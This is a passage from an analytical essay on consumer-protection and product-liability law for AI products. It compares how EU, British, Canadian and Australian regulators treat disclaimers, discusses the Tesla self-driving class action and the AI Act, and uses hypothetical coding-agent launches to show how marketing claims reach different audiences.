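The authority didn't rule that DeepSeek had broken the law, but it treated the risk of invented answers as information people need when choosing and using a chatbot, and the quality of the warning as something a regulator can negotiate. If DeepSeek's users still can't tell which answers to check, the commitments may satisfy the authority without changing their behavior much.

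European fines depend largely on national law. A 2019 EU amendment required each country to allow fines of at least 4% of a company's annual turnover in the countries concerned, but only for widespread infringements that authorities pursue together. A European Parliament summary gives €2 million as the alternative. The penalty for a breach in a single country can be much smaller. In the German case, Tesla faced no fine for the original advertising, but it had to pay €299.60 towards the association's costs and would have risked up to €250,000 for each breach of the court's order.

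The directive may change, because the European Commission includes it in a review of consumer law on "digital fairness". Amendments that took effect on 27 September 2026 are a possible model. They ban vague environmental labels such as "eco-friendly" unless the company can demonstrate recognised excellent performance, but no similar ban applies to "autonomous" or "intelligent".

### Britain

Britain kept the European test after leaving the EU. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the British regulations based on the directive with equivalent provisions, as Lewis Silkin expected in *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024). The provisions took effect on 6 April 2025, and the test is still whether a product's "overall presentation" is likely to deceive an average consumer who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect.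 British courts may consider *Compass Banca* but don't have to follow it, because the judgment came after Britain left.

The advertising industry's own code is more explicit about small print. It allows a qualification to clarify a claim but not to contradict it, which is almost exactly the FTC's rule. The Advertising Standards Authority, which applies the code, would probably accept "drafts your return for you to check" but reject "replaces an accountant" with a footnote telling people to hire one. The Authority can have an advertisement withdrawn, but it can't fine anyone.

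The main change in 2025 was that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) no longer needs a court to enforce consumer law. It can now decide that a company has broken the law and fine it up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of £2 billion could be fined £200 million for a first offence, whereas the FTC often can't get any money for one.

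Britain's CMA now investigates advertising cases, decides them and sets the fine itself, though a company it fines can appeal to a court. Enforcement is quicker because cases no longer start in court, but giving the CMA all three roles also makes the worry about officials reading their own meaning into an advertisement more serious. Less than a year after Britain gave the CMA this power, an American appeals court decided in *Intuit* that the FTC may not judge deceptive advertising cases itself. The CMA's first investigations under the new powers, announced in November 2025, were about online pricing, so nobody knows yet how it will interpret a claim about what an AI product can do.

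### Canada's credulous consumer

In 1999 Jean-Marc Richard received a letter from the publisher of *Time* magazine announcing in bold capitals that he had won a cash prize of $833,337. Smaller type said that this was true only if he held the winning entry and returned it in time. Richard sent back the form, took out a subscription and waited for the cheque, but he never received one.

Quebec's consumer statute requires courts to consider the "general impression" a message gives and, where relevant, the literal meaning of its words. The province's appeal court ruled for Time, reasoning that a consumer of average intelligence, scepticism and curiosity would not have been fooled. In *Richard v. Time* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada disagreed. It held that the statute protects a "credulous and inexperienced" consumer, someone willing to trust a merchant and with no particular skill at spotting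 tricks. The general impression is what that person takes from a first contact with the whole advertisement, including its layout. The sentences in Time's letter were literally true when read in full, but the court thought the law shouldn't require people to analyse them that closely.

Richard got C$1,000 in compensation and C$15,000 in punitive damages, well below the C$100,000 in punitive damages that the trial judge had awarded.

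Companies can fairly complain that this makes them write for the least careful customer. The court tried to answer this objection by describing a consumer who still takes ordinary care to notice what is obvious. In practice, though, a condition has to be nearly as noticeable as the promise it limits. EU law allows a practice that fools only very credulous people, so a letter like Time's might conceivably be legal there but not in Quebec. Most European judges would probably rule against it too, however.

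*Richard* concerned a Quebec statute that doesn't protect people buying for a business. The federal Competition Act also uses the general impression, but it applies to claims made to the public across Canada. In a 2013 case about the mobile phone brand Chatr, an Ontario judge considered the impression that advertising would give a "credulous and technically inexperienced" customer. Chatr's owner, Rogers, largely won, because the judge found that the advertised claim of "fewer dropped calls" than new rivals was not misleading. Rogers still had to pay C$500,000 because it had not tested the claim properly in some cities before advertising there.

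The Act's requirement that a company conduct an "adequate and proper test" before making a claim about a product's performance may matter more to AI developers than the credulous consumer standard. The test has to support the general impression the claim creates, so a benchmark of single ledger entries would not be adequate for "replaces an accountant". In *Moffatt*, the tribunal relied on negligent misrepresentation to hold Air Canada to its chatbot's answer, so it didn't need any of these rules.

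A federal penalty can reach C$10 million for a first case or three times the benefit the company gained, whichever is greater. If the benefit can't be calculated, 3% of the company's worldwide revenue replaces the figure of three times the benefit.

### Australia's dominant message

TPG, an Australian internet provider, advertised unlimited broadband for A$29.99 a month. In much less prominent text, it added that customers had to rent a telephone line from TPG for another A$30 a month and pay a set-up fee. Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued TPG.

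The trial judge imposed a penalty of A$2 million. An appeal court cut it to A$50,000, reasoning that people shopping for broadband would read the whole advertisement and knew that companies often sold broadband with a telephone line. In *ACCC v. TPG* (2013), the High Court restored the original penalty by four votes to one. The majority judged the advertisements by their "dominant message", which was the attractive price. It thought many people would take in only the general thrust, and blamed TPG for stressing some words and relegating the rest "to relative obscurity".

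The majority also distinguished an older ruling in which the court had expected furniture shoppers to look for a label. Someone standing in front of a chair they are about to buy has a reason to inspect it closely, unlike someone half-watching a television advertisement. TPG's customers would learn the full price before signing up, but this made no difference because the advertisement had already drawn them into dealing with the company.

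A judge applying *TPG* to the bookkeeping launch would probably find that the dominant message was "replaces an accountant". The company's best answer would be that customers handing over a year's accounts take care, as they would when buying a chair, rather than paying partial attention, as they might to a television advertisement. That might be right for the contract page, but not for the launch that brought the florist there. Australian law would also protect her where most of these systems would not, because its ban on misleading conduct "in trade or commerce" covers business customers as well as consumers.

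The ACCC has sued over the marketing of an AI product, though the dispute is about price rather than ability. In October 2025 it accused Microsoft of misleading some 2.7 million Australians when it added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 subscriptions and raised the price. Microsoft's messages offered subscribers two choices, paying more or cancelling. The ACCC alleged that they left out a third, a plan without Copilot at the old price, which subscribers saw only after they had started to cancel. Microsoft later apologised and offered refunds. As in *TPG*, consumers could find the missing information if they went far enough through the process, but the regulator argues that few would do so.

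### The AI Act: marketing as part of a product's purpose

Most advertising law is concerned with what buyers believed, but the EU's AI Act uses marketing to help decide which safety rules a system must meet. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as selecting job applicants. Whether a system is high-risk usually depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in the instructions for use, "promotional or sales materials and statements", and the technical documentation.

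Suppose a company sells an agent for summarising documents, and its terms forbid using it to choose staff. In the sales video, the agent ranks 60 applicants for a job at a bakery. A regulator could treat recruitment as an intended purpose based on the video. The definition doesn't rank the sources or cover conflicts between them, so the company could argue that the express ban should prevail, but that argument is weak if the video is how the company finds customers.

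If the agent is high-risk, the company has to assess its risks, design it so that people can oversee it, and state its accuracy in the instructions. A boast can therefore oblige a company to publish the kind of accuracy figure that the bookkeeping company put in its system card. Developers may respond by making their marketing vaguer, with phrases like "for all your work", which would tell buyers less and leave regulators to argue about what they cover.

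The definition has applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, while American courts are still debating whether chatbots are products. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses. The baker burned by an oven agent could therefore sue under it, but the florist couldn't use it to recover the tax penalty.

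A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including "the presentation and the characteristics of the product" and its instructions. Lawyers have long understood "presentation" in the older directive to include advertising. The advertisement showing the baker napping would therefore count against the oven company, much as it would under Florida's consumer expectations test.

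The directive's introduction adds that warnings can't by themselves make "an otherwise defective product safe", and that a company can't escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". The introduction guides judges but doesn't bind them as the articles do, and judges still consider the product's instructions. A good warning can therefore help a company whose product has a danger that nobody could reasonably remove. But it won't save a company from liability if the company could have installed a lockout on the gas. The articles themselves forbid a company to limit its liability to an injured person by contract, so it can't do this through its terms of service.

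Bystanders gain the most from the directive, because a third party's fault doesn't reduce what the maker of a defective product owes the victim. In *Benavides*, Tesla had to pay only its own 33% share of the compensation. Under the directive, it would have owed the full $129 million, on the Florida jury's valuation, and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. But the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, which made up most of the American award.

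### The four tests compared

The table covers the general rules on misleading advertising.

| System | Notional reader | Whether a disclaimer can cure a claim | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Average consumer, reasonably informed and observant | Yes, if it is clear and timely | Varies by country; for widespread breaches pursued jointly, at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned |
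| Britain | The same average consumer | Yes, if it clarifies and doesn't contradict | £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Canada | Credulous and inexperienced consumer in Quebec; similar in *Chatr* | Only if it changes the general impression on first contact | Federal: C$10 million or three times the benefit, whichever is higher; 3% of worldwide revenue if the benefit can't be calculated |
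| Australia | Ordinary member of the audience, who may absorb only the general thrust | Only if it is prominent enough to change the dominant message | As raised in 2022: A$50 million or three times the benefit, whichever is higher; if the benefit can't be calculated, 30% of turnover during the breach can replace it |

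## Weighing statements that reach different audiences

Whether a court assumes an alert reader or a credulous one, it also has to decide which statements that reader saw. This is easy for a single advertisement, because everyone who watched Kraft's commercial saw the same thing. But an AI developer may describe a product in a keynote, an interview, a sales page and a system card, and hardly anyone sees all four. If a court counts everything the company published, the company can nearly always point to a cautious sentence somewhere, and its opponents can nearly always find a boast. It is more workable to define the whole message as the statements that one audience probably saw before making a particular decision.

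### A procedure for several channels

No court has adopted the following steps as a set, but they draw on rules that regulators and judges already use:

1. Fix the audience and the decision it was making.
2. Gather the statements that this audience probably met before the decision.
3. Write down, in plain sentences, the claims those statements conveyed together.
4. Compare each claim with how the product performed on the date of the decision.
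5. Ask whether any qualification reached the audience in time and changed the claim.
6. Judge whether the false part was material to the decision.

The first step matters because one person may make several decisions. A notice inside the product comes too late to affect the purchase, but it may still stop the user from relying on a wrong answer.

The second step usually needs the most evidence. A company often knows which link brought a customer to the sign-up page, which emails she opened and which pages she had to pass through before paying, though nobody can reconstruct everything she saw. The date in the fourth step prevents a company from excusing a false claim because the product improved six months later. It also prevents a customer from complaining that an accurate claim became false after she had bought and stopped using the product.

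### One coding agent, three audiences

Suppose a company launches an agent that writes software. At the keynote, the agent adds online payments to a shop's website in nine minutes. A week later, the chief executive tells a television interviewer that the agent "does the work of a senior engineer". In the system card, published on launch day, the company reports that the agent succeeded in 100 of 200 test jobs. It succeeded in 88 of the 100 jobs that would take a skilled person about an hour, but 12 of the 100 that would take a day.

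A retired teacher watches the keynote and the interview, then subscribes to the agent because she wants it to build a ticket-booking site for her choir, a job that would take a professional about a day. An insurance company with 60 programmers is considering the same agent. Its engineers get the system card from the salesperson and try the agent for two weeks. A regulator later investigates.

| | Home user | Corporate buyer | Regulator |
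|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to subscribe | Whether to license the agent for 60 programmers | Whether to act against the company |
| Statements met | Keynote and interview | Keynote, interview and system card, plus its own trial | All of them, plus internal records |
| Claim conveyed | "It can build my site without a programmer" | "It does most short jobs and few long ones" | Whatever each group of buyers understood |
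| Performance | 12 in 100 on jobs of that length | As the company described | Different for each group |
| Qualification in time | None | The system card | Only for buyers who received the card |
| Likely result | Deceived | Not deceived | A case over the marketing to home users |

The card's headline figure would also have misled the teacher. If the company had put "succeeds in 50% of test jobs" beside the sign-up button, she would have expected an even chance of getting her site, when the success rate for a job like hers was about one in eight. A qualification has to fit the task the audience has in mind.

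The insurer can use the same figures to make money. Suppose an engineer needs 15 minutes to check an hour-long job and an hour to check a day-long one, and that failed work is worth nothing:

Average time saved = (chance of success × time the job would take) − time spent checking

Hour-long job: 0.88 × 60 − 15 ≈ 38 minutes

Day-long job: 0.12 × 480 − 60 ≈ −2 minutes

The insurer should give the agent the short jobs and keep the long ones. The teacher can't do this, because she has only one job and can't check the code. She will therefore probably take "does the work of a senior engineer" as close to a promise, while the insurer's engineers, who know what senior engineers do, will probably take it as a boast.

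The insurer's position would change if the card described an older version of the agent or the salesperson had repeated the "senior engineer" line in a written proposal about day-long jobs. Having engineers doesn't help a buyer spot a fact the seller has hidden.

The regulator has read everything, which makes its own impression a poor guide to anyone else's. It should avoid averaging the audiences too. Suppose a copy test finds that the launch misled 30% of home users but only 2% of engineers, and that engineers make up 90% of the people who saw it:

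Share of the whole audience misled = (0.10 × 30%) + (0.90 × 2%) = 4.8%

That figure is too low to win most deception cases, while 30% of home users would be more than enough. If the company aimed the launch at both groups, the FTC's rule on targeted groups supports judging them separately. The company could object that a regulator might keep dividing the audience until it found some small group that misunderstood. The regulator should therefore use groups the company itself sells to, such as customers on the home plan.

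### Who saw Tesla's hardware claim

Judging what an audience saw is harder when thousands of people sue together. In early 2017, Thomas LoSavio paid Tesla $8,000 for the Enhanced Autopilot and Full Self-Driving packages. His case eventually relied on two statements, Tesla's claim that its cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving and Musk's prediction that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country.

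In a class action, one person sues for many, and the court has to find that the questions the group shares outweigh the individual ones. In August 2025, Judge Rita Lin certified three classes of California buyers in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025). Two classes sought money for people who had paid for Full Self-Driving, and the third sought a court order against Tesla. She excluded people who had bought only Enhanced Autopilot and anyone Tesla's arbitration clause kept out of court.

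The drivers had to show that practically every class member had been exposed to the hardware claim. This is simple when the claim is on a label. Tesla's claim was not, but the company had no independent dealers and ran no television advertisements, so its website was the main source of information. The claim was on the Autopilot page from October 2016 to August 2024. Judge Lin inferred that almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on the package would have read Tesla's description of it there.

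Tesla answered with traffic figures showing that more than 11 million people visited its website in December 2019, but only about 14,000, or roughly one in 800, visited the Autopilot page. The judge rightly thought this was the wrong comparison because most of the 11 million had not come to buy Full Self-Driving. The useful figure would have been the share of Full Self-Driving buyers who opened the page, which Tesla's table didn't include.

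The judge refused to certify a class over the cross-country prediction. Musk had made it only four times, and there was no evidence that it had ever been on the website. He has more than 200 million followers, but one of the posts drew about 300 responses and another about 2,300. A large following is therefore weak evidence that customers saw a particular post.

Tesla also relied on its qualifications. The Autopilot page made self-driving dependent on "validation and regulatory approval", but the judge found that this did not negate the hardware claim, since a buyer could believe the car had the right hardware and was only waiting for approval. She thought a jury might even find that the wording had led buyers to blame regulators for the delay. The drivers had evidence that Tesla had never applied for the approval it would need in California. Tesla's manuals and contracts didn't help Tesla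 either, because they described what the cars could do at the time, while the claim concerned what the hardware would eventually make possible.

On appeal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce backed Tesla's argument that not every buyer had seen the claim (*U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Losavio v. Tesla Inc. Ninth Circuit*, 2026). It added that a class can't include substantial numbers of people who were never exposed to the claim. The drivers replied in April 2026 that the evidence supported "an inference of class exposure" (Mealey's, *Tesla Driver Defends Class Certification Based On Unfair ‘Self-Driving’ Claims*, 2026).

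The Ninth Circuit sided with Tesla on 16 October because the judges found too many individual questions about what buyers had seen, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). *Tesla Just Won in Court* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that buyers could order the package without visiting the Autopilot page. The decision isn't binding precedent, and the judges did not consider whether the hardware claim was true. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to clarify the standard.

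The ruling fits *Kahn* better than it may seem to, because a court that doubts whether customers read optional disclaimers should also doubt whether they read optional promotional claims. In both cases, the judges declined to assume that customers read a page they could skip. That hurt Anthropic, which had put its explanation on such a page, and helped Tesla, which had put its claim on one.

Still, Judge Lin's inference seems a good guess about most buyers, who would probably read the seller's description before spending thousands of dollars on software. But a class action needs evidence that covers nearly every buyer, so a company could mislead most of its customers and still defeat one. Few of those customers would then sue alone, because a lawyer would cost more than the package. This gives companies a reason to put their boldest claims on pages that buyers can skip.

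But every class member had paid for something called "Full Self-Driving". A claim based on the name would avoid the exposure problem, but the claims that survived Tesla's motion to dismiss rested on the two statements. A name or label doesn't guarantee a class either, because shoppers may all see the same words and understand them differently. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed the certification of a class of shoppers who had bought eggs labelled "pasture raised", because they lacked common proof that the label had deceived them, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Ninth Circuit reverses class certification in deceptive advertising litigation*. Gibson Dunn's *Class Actions 2025 Fourth Quarter Update* (2026) draws a similar lesson from a case about Folgers coffee, in which the firm represented the seller.

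The FTC can seek refunds without proving that each buyer relied on a claim, under *FTC v. Figgie International* (1993), a Ninth Circuit case about heat detectors. The agency has to show that the company made material misrepresentations, spread them widely and sold the product. The company then has to prove that buyers did not rely on the misrepresentations. Investors have a similar advantage, because courts often presume that a public misstatement affected the share price everyone paid. The same optional web page could therefore support an FTC case but not a consumer class action.

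### Whether the procedure punishes candour

The coding company voluntarily published its results by length of job, so the teacher's lawyer can quote the 12 in 100 to prove that the keynote was misleading. Her lawyer would have much less evidence against a rival that had tested nothing. Developers can therefore fairly complain that they may be better off not knowing how their products perform, or at least not publishing the results.

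The card did protect the company against the insurer, which read it. The company could also have kept the card and dropped the "senior engineer" boast, which is what the lawsuit is about. The rival still has to satisfy the FTC's substantiation rule.

But California courts don't let private plaintiffs win merely by showing that an advertiser lacked evidence. Plaintiffs have to prove the claim false, which is harder if the company never ran a test. In a private suit, the candid company may be worse off than its rival.

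In American courts, an injured person generally can't use a repair made after the accident to prove that the company was at fault, partly because companies might otherwise put off repairs. Excluding system cards in the same way would go too far, because the card existed before the teacher subscribed and may be the only good evidence of how often the agent fails. It would be better to let her use the card to prove the claim false, but count its publication in the company's favour when setting a penalty or deciding whether the company meant to deceive. The credit should be smaller if the executive had read the card before the interview.

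### Claims that nobody made

A second objection is that the procedure lets lawyers assemble a claim from remarks that nobody intended to go together. The keynote showed one real success, and the chief executive gave an opinion about engineers, but neither the presenter nor the executive told the teacher that the agent would build her choir's site. In *Kraft*, a single advertisement linked the milk to the calcium, so Kraft had at least chosen to present them together.

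Customers combine remarks whether or not the company intends it, and a company that uses a keynote and an interview to sell one product can expect some people to see both. The objection succeeds when no real customer could have encountered the remarks together. If the executive had made the "senior engineer" remark at a private dinner for investors, or two years earlier about another product, it should play no part in the teacher's case. A lawyer should have to describe a plausible sequence of events, such as a customer watching the keynote, seeing the interview the next week and then subscribing.

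Judge Lin mostly kept to that limit in rejecting the cross-country class. She applied it less strictly when she assumed that news stories and YouTube videos reinforced Tesla's "core message" even if they didn't contain the hardware claim. She took that idea from a California case about tobacco companies, which had advertised for decades. The assumption is riskier for AI products, because what a company promises may have little to do with what it sells six months later.

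### Compelled disclosure and free speech

If a regulator orders the company to state a failure rate in its advertising, the company can object that the First Amendment protects it from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. The leading case is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He promised they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. Ohio disciplined him for the omission, and the Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline.

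The Court held that a state may require an advertiser to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of its service. The requirement must be justified, reasonably related to preventing deception, and not so burdensome that it discourages the advertising. This test is easier for the government to meet than the test for banning truthful speech, because the advertiser loses little by adding a fact.

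"The agent succeeded in 12 of 100 day-long test jobs" seems hard for the company to dispute. It might argue that the jobs were unusually hard, but that would be awkward if its own researchers had chosen them. The company could more easily challenge a figure from a test that a regulator picked, or a required statement that the agent "poses serious risks to society", since that statement is a judgment on a disputed question.

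Later cases have set limits. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made unlicensed pregnancy centres include a 29-word notice in their advertisements, in as many as 13 languages. The Court thought the notice might drown out a centre's own message, and California hadn't shown that the notice was needed. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit found that another California law probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define terms such as hate speech and misinformation. A law requiring developers to publish their opinions about a model's values could have the same problem.

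The free speech objection is strong against long or opinionated notices, but most deception cases don't need them. A regulator can order the company to stop giving home users a misleading impression and let it choose how. The company could state the failure rate, show a more typical job, or drop the line about senior engineers.

### Preventing and correcting the mismatch

The best place to disclose an agent's limits is probably inside the demonstration. While the agent works, the company could display "In our tests, it completed 12 of 100 jobs that take a professional a day" on the screen. Almost everyone who saw the success would also see the sentence, and it would remain in the clip when people shared it. Similarly, under the FTC's 2009 endorsement guides, an advertiser that can't show that a testimonial's result is typical should disclose what customers can generally expect. Nobody seems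 to have tested this kind of disclosure in a live AI demonstration, and viewers may still give more weight to a vivid success than to a number.

Surveying people before the launch would help answer that. The company could show the keynote to home users and programmers separately, and rewrite it if many of the home users thought they would never need a programmer. But a bad result becomes evidence of what the company knew, so its lawyers may advise it not to ask. The FTC could reduce that fear by publishing an acceptable survey design and giving substantial weight to a good result. It would have to keep the right to disagree, though, or companies would soon learn to write surveys they couldn't fail.

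Corrective advertising comes after the harm. Warner-Lambert had advertised Listerine as a remedy for colds for decades when the FTC started a case against it in 1972. The FTC ordered the company to state in its next $10 million or so of advertising that Listerine would not help prevent colds or sore throats, and a federal appeals court largely upheld the order in 1977. If correcting the coding company's launch also took five years, the company would be correcting claims about an agent it no longer sold. Quickly emailing every home subscriber and offering a refund would do more good.

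Regulators could also give a system card more weight when the company's marketing repeats its findings. If the sales page gives the figure for day-long jobs beside the price, a regulator could presume that buyers saw it. If the figure is only in the card, the company would have to show that the particular audience received it, as the insurer did. This would reward the company for making the card useful to customers, but also tempt it to repeat only the flattering number. A sales page that advertised the agent for whole projects and quoted 88 successes in 100 would be accurate but still mislead the teacher, so the company should get credit only for figures that match the jobs it advertises.
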